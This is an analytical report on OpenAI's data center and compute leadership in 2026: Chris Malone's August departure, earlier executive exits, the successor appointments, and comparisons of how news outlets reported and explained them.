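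Growth may partly explain why the job was divided. OpenAI's computing capacity more than tripled in 2025, to about 1.9 GW, and its data center staff had been organized by project. With many sites under way at once, it would be inefficient for each project to have its own designers and negotiators. Growth alone would not explain why a company with so many sites had no construction group, but the change of strategy does, and it came before the new appointments.

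Some coverage made the change sound more final than it was. The Deep Dive wrote that OpenAI had scrapped its plans to build and own data centers. Oladimeji wrote more cautiously that OpenAI was still pursuing the Stargate buildout with Oracle and SoftBank but might scale back its expansion. The second account has held up better, since OpenAI planned its own campus in Georgia later in the year.

### The April departures

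The leadership announced in March lasted less than four weeks. On April 9, The Information reported that Hoeschele had left OpenAI and that two of his colleagues had told staff they were going too. Shamez Hemani handled business development and strategy for compute, and Anuj Saharan also had a leading role in the computing organization.

News outlets later disagreed about who left with Hoeschele. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, wrote that Hoeschele left with two colleagues and that Data Center Dynamics named them as Heyde and Hemani. OpenAI's statement settles the question, since a spokesperson thanked "Peter, Shamez, and Anuj" for their contributions (quoted in Munene, *OpenAI Reshapes Compute Team as Three Executives Exit and Stargate UK Pauses*). Heyde had already left before the March reorganization, so the data center organization lost four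 senior people in roughly the first four months of the year.

Reports also differed on where the three were going. Munene relayed early reports that they would all join the same unnamed startup. A day after The Information's article, Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported that all three were joining Meta. Bloomberg's sources were also anonymous, but its account is later and more specific, and Constantin still named Meta as Hoeschele's destination in October. The startup version was probably wrong, or out of date by the time it spread.

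Meta had a use for them because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had set up a group called Meta Compute in January to manage the company's AI computing capacity, and its two heads reported directly to him, according to The Information. Meta could also finance data centers on a scale that OpenAI could not. That may have appealed to people who had joined OpenAI to build data centers, though OpenAI gave no reason for the departures in its statement.

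OpenAI reportedly did not plan to replace Hoeschele directly. It pointed instead to Katti's recent appointment as head of "industrial compute", a term that had been part of Hoeschele's title a few months earlier. Katti seems to have taken on much of the commercial work. Uday Ruddarraju, who took over from Katti in October, praised him for "maintaining the commercial partnerships" and said that he himself would now have to spend more time on that side of the business.

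Malone had outlasted Hoeschele, his former counterpart, but Katti took over Hoeschele's responsibilities. Katti was now both Malone's boss and the company's main dealmaker for data centers.

OpenAI also paused Stargate UK, a project with Nvidia and the data center company Nscale that was to start with up to 8,000 Nvidia chips and possibly grow to 31,000. OpenAI said it was waiting for the "right conditions" for a long-term investment, while news reports cited high energy prices and regulation.

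### The summer appointments

In July 2026 Ruddarraju became chief technology officer for computing, or "CTO, Compute". He announced the promotion on LinkedIn, according to *Uday Ruddaraju Appointed CTO, Compute At Microsoft-Backed OpenAI* (Kulkarni, 2026), published on July 19. *OpenAl elevates Uday Ruddaraju to CTO* (Kumar, 2026) describes the job as building the world's largest computing infrastructure for frontier AI models.

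Ruddarraju studied in Hyderabad and moved to the United States in 2011 for a master's degree at the University of Minnesota. He later worked at eBay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad’s Ruddarraju from CBIT is OpenAI Compute CTO* (2026). He then spent nearly six years at the stock-trading company Robinhood, where he rose from software engineer to head of infrastructure, according to Morris's *OpenAI Promotes Compute Infrastructure Leader to CTO Role*. Morris also reports that he then ran infrastructure engineering at Elon Musk's xAI and X. At xAI he worked on training the Grok 3 model, which used 100,000 chips.

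He had been at OpenAI since July 2025 and, according to Morris, was head of compute and infrastructure. His new post covered compute strategy and the infrastructure for training models. Katti had been in charge of the compute plan, so their jobs overlapped, much as Katti's and Malone's had.

In July, Katti also took on a project called GPT-Infra, which uses OpenAI's models for work such as designing chips. OpenAI may have wanted someone else to handle more of the computing work while he did this, though he continued to oversee Stargate.

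Ruddarraju came from software rather than mechanical engineering, Malone's field, and specialized in making large numbers of servers work together. His skills are arguably more useful than Malone's to a company that rents most of its servers. By late August he was also leading the data center team, according to TechRadar, which listed him separately from an unnamed CTO for computing, although he held that post too.

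By then, two other people had taken charge of parts of the data center work. Spas Lazarov, who had done the same work at Apple, led data center engineering, though it is unclear when he began leading it. Like Ruddarraju, he had joined OpenAI in July 2025. LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Hires Engineers From xAI, Tesla, Meta and Apple* (2025) quoted him as saying he would design and build AI infrastructure, including its power and cooling. He arrived four months after Malone with much the same expertise, so OpenAI had a possible successor for the engineering side almost from the start.

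Brent Mayo, another former xAI executive, headed data center building and delivery. Mayo had worked on oil rigs in Dubai and South Korea before he joined xAI and built its supercomputers in Memphis, according to a profile in The Information. While at xAI, he told local politicians and environmental activists at a meeting in Memphis City Hall that Musk was upset by opposition to the data center and therefore wanted to cancel a plant that would have let it use recycled wastewater for cooling, according to two people who were present.

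Mayo held the OpenAI job by August 26, when Oladimeji reported it, but his start date is uncertain too. OpenAI had again put someone in charge of construction, and it chose Mayo even though it had hired Malone to do that kind of work.

Someone else now ran each of the three parts of the job that Data Centre Magazine had described, assuming Saddock still managed the sites. Lazarov ran engineering, which must have included much of the design work Malone and Caulfield had shared, and Mayo ran construction. The Next Web reported that other people were also leading a revived effort to lease whole facilities.

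TechRadar wrote that OpenAI had split up Malone's responsibilities before he left, and the March reorganization and Ruddarraju's promotion support that. But the start dates of Mayo's and Lazarov's new roles are unclear, so OpenAI may have given them the last parts of Malone's job only once it knew he was leaving.

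## August 2026: the departure and how it was reported

Malone left OpenAI in the week of August 17, 2026, and the press reported it the following week. Gizmodo's *Head of Data Centers at OpenAI Reportedly Quits* and Hess (2026), *Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures*, published August 26, both date the departure to "last week". Nvidia had agreed on August 17 to back the Ohio campus that OpenAI is leasing, so Malone left within days of OpenAI's largest whole-facility lease. None of the accounts connects the two events.

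### The order of the reports

Anissa Gardizy broke the story in The Wall Street Journal. In March, Gardizy had reported for The Information that OpenAI was turning to cloud rental. According to The Next Web, the Journal's article appeared on a Monday, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed Malone's departure to Dina Bass of Bloomberg later that day.

That Monday was August 24. *IPO 앞둔 오픈AI, 핵심 인력 잇단 이탈…데이터센터 총괄도 떠나* (Jeong [정], 2026), a South Korean retelling of the Journal's article, gives the date as August 25. August 24 is more likely, because CFi (中财网) also reported in *OpenAI数据中心主管离职 AI巨头高管变动引关注* (2026) that the spokesperson confirmed the exit on Monday. Jeong may have used a later version of the Journal's article. Malone's last week at OpenAI is the same on either date.

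OpenAI then sent CNBC a statement. CNBC probably published its article on August 25. The Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家), in *在职约17个月* (2026), dated the article August 26, but ITHome posted its own account at 8:37 that morning in Beijing, when it was still the evening of August 25 in New York. OpenAI gave TechCrunch much the same statement. Fortune covered the exit on August 27, and TechRadar followed on September 1, noting that the Journal had broken the story the week before, in August.

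The accounts also differ on how long Malone had been in the job. ITHome took a start date of March 2025 from LinkedIn and counted about 17 months. TechRadar and The Next Web also gave about 17 months, while Oladimeji wrote 18 months and Outlook Business a year and a half. Depending on the day in March, the true figure is between a little under 17 months and a little over 17 and a half, so 17 is the better round number. The longer figure works only if March 2025 and August 2026 both count as full months. Jeong wrote that Malone had joined "last March" without giving a year, which a reader would naturally take to mean March 2026, a year too late, making the stay only five months.

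### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI confirmed only that Malone no longer worked there. Its statement to CNBC, as Outlook Business quoted it, does not mention him. In it, OpenAI said that it had reorganized its infrastructure organization and had "a strong, deeply experienced data center team in place" with "clear leadership". When Peter Hoeschele and two colleagues left in April, a spokesperson thanked all three by name. The difference could mean that Malone left on less friendly terms, but the outlets may also have left out a thank-you to him.

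OpenAI answered a question about Malone with a sentence about a reorganization. This invited readers to connect the two, but the company did not say that one had led to the other.

The statement also circulated in two versions. Outlook Business, citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI said it had reorganized "earlier this year", as did Jiemian News (界面新闻) in *OpenAI数据中心项目高管克里斯·马龙已离职* (2026). ITHome, also citing CNBC, has "recently" instead, as do Cailian (财联社), in *OpenAI数据中心负责人离职 高管接连出走引发关注* (2026), and Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune's *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*. TechRadar reported that the version OpenAI gave TechCrunch also used "recently". The longer quotations otherwise match closely, so either OpenAI or CNBC probably changed the opening words.

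It isn't clear which version of the statement came first. Cailian used "recently" at 6:27 a.m. Beijing time on August 26, Jiemian used "earlier this year" about an hour later, and ITHome used "recently" an hour after that. If someone corrected the statement, "earlier this year" is more likely to be the correction, because the only reorganization that news outlets had described in any detail took place in March. "Recently" could still be accurate if OpenAI meant July, when Uday Ruddarraju became chief technology officer for computing.

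The wording affects how the exit looks. If the reorganization was recent, Malone seems to have left as soon as OpenAI changed the job. If it was the one in March, he stayed another five months, long enough for something else to have prompted the exit.

Osmonbekov's article says OpenAI's statement was that "he had 'recently reorganized'" the infrastructure team, which wrongly suggests that Malone was responsible for the change. In the fuller quotations, the subject is "we", meaning OpenAI.

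Neither OpenAI nor Malone gave a reason for the departure. Bloomberg sent Malone a message on LinkedIn and got no reply. When TechRadar published its article on September 1, neither had said where he was going next.

### What the Journal's unnamed sources said

Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Data Center Chief Departs Amid Latest Leadership Shake-Up* noted that the Journal had relied on anonymous sources and that several outlets, including CNBC, later confirmed the story. But OpenAI confirmed only Malone's exit. The other outlets were repeating the Journal when they described OpenAI's plans for its data centers.

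The most important of those claims was that OpenAI was reviving some data center projects, particularly ones in which it would lease entire facilities. Jiemian attributed this to people familiar with the matter. Gizmodo quoted the Journal as saying that "other leaders are heading that effort".

This claim is fairly well supported for an anonymous one. OpenAI had publicly agreed to lease the Ohio campus a week earlier, so it was pursuing at least one project of this kind. The retellings omit which projects had stopped and were now restarting, and whether Malone had ever worked on them. The Next Web wrote that other people were leading the effort "in Malone's place", which goes a little further than the line Gizmodo quoted, since the work may never have been his.

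The Journal also reported that Malone's reporting line had changed. TechRadar dated the change to "weeks" before his exit, but Jeong, describing the same Journal article, wrote only that it came after the reorganization, which is consistent with a change in March. The "weeks" probably came from TechRadar rather than the Journal's sources.

A similar misunderstanding probably led TechRadar to count an unnamed chief technology officer in addition to Ruddarraju, Brent Mayo and Spas Lazarov. The Next Web had written that neither the Journal nor Bloomberg named the new officer. A week later, TechRadar wrote that OpenAI had not named the officer.

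But Oladimeji and Jeong had both reported on August 26 that Ruddarraju held the title, so the work had gone to three people, not four. TechRadar also wrote that OpenAI had "since appointed" the officer, although Ruddarraju had held the title for about a month when Malone left. OpenAI cannot have created the post to fill the vacancy unless it knew in July that Malone would leave.

### What writers inferred

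With no reason on record, writers supplied several explanations, most commonly assuming that Malone had chosen to leave. Gizmodo called the exit an "apparent resignation", Fortune's headline said he had quit, and Crowdfund Insider wrote that he had "stepped down". They may well be right, but OpenAI said only that he was no longer with the company, which would be equally true if it had asked him to leave or if the two sides had agreed on his departure.

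Hess presented the exit as an example of the industry's difficulty keeping talented people, even at companies that pay very well. TechRadar argued that OpenAI had "essentially dismantled his job" beforehand. These readings are hard to reconcile, because a company has a retention problem when it loses someone it wanted to keep, and OpenAI had already given much of Malone's work to other people. TechRadar's reading has better evidence, since the division of the job is well documented, but that evidence doesn't show whose decision the departure was. Someone may leave in frustration after their job shrinks, or a company may shrink a job because it knows the person is leaving.

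Several articles reported the exit alongside public hostility to data centers. Gizmodo cited a Heatmap poll in which 75% of Americans opposed data center development in their area, and joked that anyone with Malone's job title would be tempted to leave. Osmonbekov quoted Sam Altman telling Time, "Clearly, people hate data centers—right now, at least." This hostility made the work harder. By July, local officials had proposed more than 120 moratoriums in 38 states, according to Osmonbekov. But neither article offers evidence that the opposition influenced Malone. He would face it at any other company that builds data centers, so it would explain his departure only if he was leaving the field, which nobody reported.

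The Next Web suggested that people who get through such an intense buildout tend to leave once their equity vests and they fully own the shares the company promised them. That is plausible as a general rule, but the article gave no details of Malone's shares and conceded that a missing explanation "proves nothing either way".

### Whether OpenAI was turning from building to leasing

The Next Web and TechRadar also concluded that the exit marked a change of strategy. The Next Web described Stargate as a construction program and the leasing of whole facilities as procurement. It argued that if OpenAI was reviving leases just as its head of construction left, the company must now favor leasing. TechRadar likewise described "a shift from construction to procurement".

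Jeong read the same Journal article and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Jeong wrote that OpenAI first tried to expand its own data centers through Stargate, then relied more on renting from cloud companies, and had recently started to pursue its own data centers again, with Ruddarraju and Mayo among those handling the work.

| Account | What OpenAI was reviving or planning | Direction of the change |
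|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | Some data center projects, specifically leases of entire facilities | From building to leasing |
| TechRadar | Leases of entire facilities | From building to leasing |
| Jeong | Construction of its own data centers | From cloud rental back to its own sites |
| Gizmodo | A new plan for building out data center capacity | None given |

The disagreement is mostly about the starting point. The Next Web compared the August plans with Stargate as announced in January 2025, when OpenAI expected to develop its own sites. Leasing is a retreat from that plan. Jeong compared them with the months just before, when OpenAI had turned to cloud rental. Compared with renting cloud capacity, leasing a whole facility gives OpenAI back some control.

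Jeong's starting point fits the word "revive" better, because a company that had been building steadily until August would have had much less to revive. When Gardizy wrote in August that the company was reviving projects, the natural comparison was with the March decision, which Gardizy had also reported.

OpenAI would also have to spend about $208 billion on servers and network equipment to fill the 8 GW planned in Ohio, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt. Under a cloud rental, a cloud company would have had to raise that money. A commitment of this size is hard to describe as a retreat from owning infrastructure, even though SB Energy will own the buildings.

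Other facts count against the idea that OpenAI turned from building to leasing when Malone left. The company had not built a data center of its own during his time there, had already agreed in January to lease the Milam County site, and was still planning its own campus in Georgia when he left. The Next Web mentioned the Georgia project in the same article but did not discuss how it fitted with a move away from construction.

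Jeong's phrase "its own data centers" is also too strong if the Journal's sources were talking only about leases, because a landlord would own the data centers. The Georgia project fits the description, but Jeong did not mention it, and it is unclear whether the sources had it in mind.

The Next Web linked building data centers to "a decade of commitments", but OpenAI's lease in Ohio runs for 20 years. The article also cited an outdated figure for the Ohio project, the $250 billion in guarantees that Nvidia had discussed. Nvidia had by then settled on guaranteeing up to $105 billion, as TechRadar reported.

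TechRadar also used an old figure, putting OpenAI's target for compute spending at roughly $600 billion by 2030. Cailian had reported a week earlier that the company had raised its forecast to about $750 billion. Katti told Time that "if anything, we should have bought a lot more", according to Osmonbekov. OpenAI was changing how it got its capacity while planning to get more, which would normally mean more work for a data center organization.

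This makes the change of strategy a poor explanation for when Malone left. A data center designer had the least to do at OpenAI after the March decision, but by August the company was moving back toward sites where it would have a say in the design, which called for the kind of work Malone had done at Google and Meta. He more likely left because OpenAI had given that work to Lazarov and Mayo, unless they took over only after he had decided to go.

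## January to December 2026: the other executive departures and their explanations

Most articles about Malone's exit described it as the latest in a series of departures. Between January and August 2026, at least 20 executives and other senior leaders, including Malone, left OpenAI or announced that they would. Whether that number is unusually high depends on how many senior people OpenAI has and how often such people normally change jobs.

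### Who left

Most of the details in the table come from Forlini's *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (2026), Hinchliffe's *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (2026), and The Next Web. A dash marks a missing or uncertain detail.

| Date in 2026 | Name and post | Time at OpenAI | Reason given | Who took over | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-March | Keith Heyde, director of physical infrastructure | — | — | Nick Saddock | — |
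| April | Kate Rouch, chief marketing officer | Under 2 years | Health | — | — |
| April | Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, Stargate | — | None | Sachin Katti, in part | Meta |
| April 17 | Kevin Weil, vice president of OpenAI for Science | — | OpenAI folded the unit into other groups | Nobody | — |
| April 17 | Bill Peebles, head of the Sora video app | — | — | Nobody; OpenAI had closed Sora | — |
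| April 17 | Srinivas Narayanan, chief technology officer for business applications | — | — | — | — |
| Between April and July | Joanne Jang, head of OpenAI Labs | — | — | — | — |
| May | James Dyett, head of sales | 3 years | Wanted to work with young companies again | — | Thrive Capital |
| May | Paul Zimmerman, head of private equity | Just over a year | — | — | Google |
| June | Barret Zoph, head of enterprise sales | 5 months, after an earlier stay from 2022 to 2024 | — | — | — |
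| July | Fidji Simo, head of applications and "AGI deployment" | About a year | Health | Greg Brockman, Jason Kwon and Sarah Friar | Adviser to OpenAI |
| July | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | — | Reorganization | One executive in charge of research and safety | — |
| July | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | — | — | — | — |
| July | Sandhini Agarwal, former leader of AI safety teams | — | — | — | — |
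| By August 10 | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | Under a year | None | — | — |
| August 11 | Brad Lightcap, special projects; chief operating officer until April | 8 years | To "start something new" | — | A new venture |
| August 13 | Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | About 8 months | Other opportunities | Dali Rajic | — |
| Week of August 17 | Chris Malone, head of data centers | 17 months | None | Uday Ruddarraju, Brent Mayo and Spas Lazarov | — |

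The published tallies stop in late August, so the table may be missing autumn departures. It also leaves out people who only changed jobs within OpenAI, as Katti did later in the year.

The last day of Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, is uncertain. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in early July that a senior safety and policy executive would leave on July 24. The headline suggests Heidecke, but Achiam announced his own departure the same week, so the executive may have been Achiam. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) is the source for the arrangement for Heidecke's successor.

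Simo held the largest job to change hands. Hinchliffe wrote that two-thirds of the company, including many other executives, had reported up to her. Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over much of her work, and the rest went to Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Friar, the chief financial officer. Friar, Simo, Rouch and Dresser had all joined within about two years to build up the business side, and by mid-August only Friar was still in her original job.

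### Why the counts differ

TechRadar reported that Business Insider had counted 13 senior departures in 2026 by August 21, and it counted Malone as the fourteenth. It did not list the 13 or say how Business Insider chose them. The table has 13 departures if we leave out Dyett, Zimmerman and the five people from the data center organization. That may be a coincidence, because other selections also add up to 13. If it is Business Insider's list, it makes little sense to add Malone but not Hoeschele, since the two ran parallel teams in 2025.

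The Next Web counted seven senior people "gone or replaced" since April but named only six: Weil, Simo, Lightcap, Dresser, Malone and the head of safety. It left out Peebles and Narayanan, who announced their exits on the same day as Weil. Its list looks more like a selection of the best-known names than a count of everyone above a certain rank.

TechCrunch and 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026) both put the number of departures at "more than a dozen". The French article covered the whole year and included team leaders as well as top executives. Its account of Malone calls for caution because it gives his start date as March 2024, a year too early, and says OpenAI attributed his exit to the reorganization, which the company's published statement did not do.

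The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) used the clearest rule for counting departures. Its article *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) counted at least 11 "core executives and key project leaders" who left between April and July 13, including the three Stargate leaders who went to Meta. It listed Lightcap separately, as a change of role, because at that point he had only moved from chief operating officer to special projects. Applying the same rule through the end of August would add Bakalar, Lightcap, Dresser and Malone, for a total of at least 15.

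April alone shows how much the definition matters. Forlini mentioned three exits that month, Outlook Business mentioned four, and the table has seven.

The outlets also differ on what counts as a departure. Simo gave up her post but still advises OpenAI. The tallies included Lightcap as soon as he announced his departure, though he planned to stay for a few more weeks. The Next Web still called him the chief operating officer, a job he had given up in April.

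### The IPO timetable

OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. A confidential filing lets the US Securities and Exchange Commission review a company's documents before investors see them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had "not decided on timing yet" and that "it may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. Its rival Anthropic had announced a similar step a week earlier.

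Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Friar and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagreed about the timeline for going public, and that the company had missed internal revenue targets. Altman told employees on Slack to expect an IPO "within the next year", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. He also told them that fast progress toward AI that builds new AI could be a reason to wait, according to Newswav's *OpenAI expects to go public 'within the next year'*.

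In August, Friar told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner* took this from CNBC, which had two sources. TechRadar added that the original target had been 2026. Altman's message in June had implied a listing by about June 2027, so Friar's wording moved the latest likely date back by half a year, to December 2027. OpenAI does not seem to have updated the timetable since.

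Companies usually list about five months after a confidential filing, according to 24matins, which would have put OpenAI's listing in November 2026. OpenAI can afford to wait because it raised $122 billion in March. It also has reasons to wait, since Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue by August and OpenAI's losses were widening.

### What could explain the departures

Illness is the best-documented explanation, but it applies to only two people. Simo went on medical leave in April after a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition she had already discussed in public. In a memo quoted in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), she wrote that she had "postponed medical tests and new therapies" throughout her time at OpenAI. She expected to be away for several weeks but stepped down in July. Rouch also left her post for health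 reasons. Because Simo's job was so large, her illness also changed who many other executives reported to, and that may have influenced some of them, though none has said so.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* described a deliberate rebuilding of the leadership. A source familiar with the matter said Brockman was assembling a team that he hoped would overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. A second source called the exits a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

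The best evidence for this account is the replacement of Dresser. When OpenAI announced that she was leaving, it named Rajic, previously president and chief operating officer of the security company Wiz, as her successor. Brockman wrote that Rajic would turn what OpenAI had learned into "repeatable execution". The April exits also fit this account. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI was closing side projects to concentrate on its main products, and moving Weil's research tool, Prism, into the team behind its coding product. Peebles had also lost the product he ran.

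Brockman's responsibilities had expanded with every departure, according to an article in The Verge relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's applications and its service for developers, joked in August that everyone reports to Brockman in the end, according to 24matins. Brockman's larger role doesn't show that he planned the exits, because it would also have grown if people had left for unrelated reasons and he had filled the gaps.

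The talk of underperformance is harder to accept. TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026) describes internal messages saying that OpenAI's revenue grew by more than 20% in July, and its revenue from corporate customers, who were Dresser's responsibility, by 32%. She may still have missed her targets, because a company planning to spend $50 billion on compute in a year needs very fast growth. But an anonymous colleague's verdict on people who have just left is weak evidence, and the company had an interest in making the exits look planned.

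OpenAI's effort to win business customers also doesn't explain the exits from safety and ethics. The departures of Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and Bakalar all became known within about six weeks. Axios cited a Wired report that OpenAI was in the middle of a messy reorganization of its alignment teams. That reorganization was deliberate, but it was separate from the effort to win business customers and had a different purpose. Zoph and Narayanan worked on products and sales for businesses, the area OpenAI wanted to expand, so the effort would explain their exits only if OpenAI wanted other people in those jobs. Nobody has reported that it did.

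Brockman said the exits were not "actually that atypical", and that OpenAI is so much in the spotlight that "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise". Outlook Business reported that he said this to CNBC, while TechRadar credited the Journal. TechRadar also presented the remark as a denial of Axios' account, but the two are compatible, because a company can deliberately replace some executives and still have no more turnover than its peers.

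Bakalar's exit supports Brockman's point about attention. OpenAI did not announce it, and the public learned of it from the Financial Times. Few newspapers would have looked into the departure of an ethics head at a less famous company. OpenAI has also lost senior people for years. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* counted at least 12 senior exits in 2025 and noted that only two of the 11 cofounders, Altman and Brockman, remained. Those earlier exits make 2026 look less unusual for OpenAI, but not necessarily for a company of its size. Attention can't explain why the chief operating officer, the chief revenue officer and Altman's top deputy left within about a month.

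The planned IPO is a plausible reason for that cluster. The Next Web argued that companies remake their leadership before listing because investors expect certain executives to be in place and to have been in the job for a while. OpenAI was already considering a listing when the changes began. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) noted on April 3 that the listing could come as soon as that year.

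But OpenAI had hired Dresser, a former chief executive of Slack, only in December 2025, and she was already the kind of executive investors expect. If the IPO explains her exit, it is because she didn't work out in the job. Upheaval before a listing is also risky, and TechCentral.ie reported that the departures were worrying investors. The IPO is an even weaker explanation for the departures of people investors would never have heard of, such as Hemani and Saharan.

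The Next Web suggested of Malone's departure that people leave once their shares vest. That could apply to others too. In June, Altman told staff that OpenAI would soon offer to buy back shares at $687.69 each, and two former employees told Forlini that many people had made about $10 million from such buybacks. Lightcap, who joined in 2018, probably made much more.

That kind of money makes it easier to leave, but it doesn't explain why someone leaves in a particular month, and a buyout also lets people turn shares into cash without resigning. Money explains the shortest stays least well. Zoph's second stay lasted five months and Dresser's job about eight, and TechCentral.ie wrote that Dresser might be giving up substantial pay by leaving so early. After 17 months, Malone had probably earned some of his shares but was unlikely to have earned all of them, since technology companies often spread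 such grants over about four years.

Four of the 20 departures were known moves to competitors. Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan joined Meta, and Zimmerman announced a move to Google. The true number could be higher, as most of the others had not said where they were going. Chang mentioned former OpenAI staff who had gone to Anthropic, but nobody in the table is known to have done so. Rival offers are a poor explanation for the departures of Weil and Peebles, whose units OpenAI was closing or breaking up, though both may have had offers as well.

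Critics and former employees quoted by TechCentral.ie blamed the departures on a "pressure cooker" culture of fast hiring and firing. Several of the executives left after short stays, but many executives at fast-growing companies do. The article did not link the culture to any particular departure.

Each explanation covers at most a handful of the exits. The most common is the closure or reorganization of a unit, which fits Weil, Peebles, Heidecke and probably several of the data center leaders. It also fits Malone, although OpenAI was still expanding Malone's work and was only reassigning it to other people.

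### How many departures would be normal

Brockman's claim is about numbers, so it can be tested. The expected number of exits is the number of senior posts times their normal annual turnover rate times the fraction of the year that has passed, which was 0.64 by August 21.

The normal rate of executive departures is uncertain because published turnover figures mostly cover chief executives and finance chiefs at listed companies, and they don't transfer well to department heads at a young private company. A range of 10% to 30% a year seems reasonable, which corresponds to an average stay of between a little over three years and ten years.

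OpenAI doesn't publish the number of its senior posts either. News coverage from 2026 names about 30 people who held posts comparable to those in the table, including the ones who left. It mostly leaves out research, finance and legal staff, so 30 is almost certainly too low. The true figure is probably between 50 and 100 if the heads of data centers and ethics count as senior, and it could be higher.

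| Senior posts | Expected exits at 10% a year | At 20% | At 30% | Yearly rate implied by 14 exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 73% |
| 50 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 44% |
| 100 | 6 | 13 | 19 | 22% |
| 150 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 15% |

With 100 senior posts, 14 exits would be unremarkable and Brockman would be right, but with 50, they would imply that senior people stay only 2.3 years on average. The calculation also has to use the same definition of "senior" for exits and posts. Counting all 20 people in the table raises the implied rate to 31% with 100 posts and 63% with 50, but if Hemani and Saharan count as senior, so should every comparable person who stayed, which increases the number of posts.

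Comparing OpenAI's departures with its own in 2025 avoids the need to count senior posts, provided their number didn't change much. At least 12 senior executives left in 2025, and at that pace about eight would have left by August 21, 2026. Instead 14 did, which is equivalent to 22 a year, or about 80% faster. If the underlying rate had stayed the same and people left independently of one another, a difference at least this large would still occur about 9% of the time. People don't leave independently, as the three exits on April 17 show, so chance could produce such a gap more often. The two counts also come from different outlets, and OpenAI was growing, so it probably had more senior people to lose in 2026. The increase may well be real, but the evidence is modest.

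The case for an exodus is stronger among top executives. Simo, Rouch, Lightcap and Dresser all held top posts at the start of the year. If OpenAI had 15 such posts and a normal turnover of 15% a year, the chance of losing four or more people by August 21 would be about 5%. At 25% a year, it would be about 21%. Excluding the two who left for health reasons leaves two departures, which is close to what either rate predicts, though this comparison slightly favors OpenAI because ordinary turnover also includes some illness. Much of the summer's apparent collapse at the top may therefore have been bad luck, combined with Lightcap's wish to do something else after eight years and the decision to replace Dresser.

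Malone's departure adds little to either case. TechRadar noted that Malone was among the least senior people on these lists by title. The departure stands out more within OpenAI's computing organization. In March, Katti had four people running three groups under him, and by the end of August at least two of them, Hoeschele and Malone, had left. Four people are too few to calculate a meaningful turnover rate, but losing half of them in five months would disrupt most teams, whatever was happening elsewhere in the company.

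## August to December 2026: the successor, the sites and the money

On October 14, 2026, about eight weeks after Malone left, Bloomberg reported that Uday Ruddarraju would take charge of computing and data centers at OpenAI. Constantin, relaying the report, wrote that Sachin Katti would give up his post within weeks but stay as an adviser, while the business leaders under him kept their jobs. Katti's side project, GPT-Infra, went to Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's chip development. Ruddarraju appears to have kept the combined post through early December.

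### One executive for computing and data centers

The three groups OpenAI set up in March all reported to Katti, so the data centers already had a single head before October. Katti's and Ruddarraju's roles began to overlap in July, when Ruddarraju became CTO, Compute, while Katti kept the data centers and the commercial deals. That overlap ended in October.

| Work | March 2026 | Late August | After October 14 |
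|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers overall | Katti | Katti | Ruddarraju |
| Infrastructure for training models | Ruddarraju, probably | Ruddarraju | Ruddarraju |
| Design and engineering | Malone and Adrian Caulfield | Spas Lazarov | Lazarov, presumably |
| Construction and delivery | No group of its own | Brent Mayo | Mayo, presumably |
| Commercial partnerships | Peter Hoeschele | Katti | Ruddarraju, with Katti's former deputies |
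| Running the sites | Nick Saddock | Saddock, presumably | Saddock, presumably |

OpenAI does not seem to have appointed a new head of data centers, and the work below the top level stayed divided. In September, TechRadar had described Malone's job as split across three executives. One of them, Ruddarraju, now had much more to do.

Putting everything under one person lets that executive change the chip order and the construction plan together when a new generation of chips needs more power per rack or a building is running late. But Ruddarraju's experience is mostly in running large clusters of servers, and he was taking over contracts that Katti had negotiated with landlords, utilities and cloud companies. He was also the third person in about a year to oversee the data centers, after Greg Brockman and Katti.

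Katti's exit may have mattered more than Malone's. According to Constantin, Katti had led the Georgia project and overseen the one in Ohio, OpenAI's two largest. Katti's exit also makes the effect of Malone's harder to measure, because any trouble at those sites after October could have come from either departure.

### The sites in hand when Malone left

OpenAI had more than half a dozen US sites under way in August. Four of them cover all three ways of getting capacity.

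| Site | Arrangement | Size | Announced dates | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Cloud rental from Oracle | 1.2 GW | Second phase powered in mid-2026 | About 824 MW of IT power in November |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Cloud rental from Oracle | About 1.4 GW | Construction from early 2026 | Still among OpenAI's planned sites in August |
| Effingham County, Georgia | Closest to a self-build | 3.2 GW of grid power | Power from 2028 to 2032 | Looking for partners in July |
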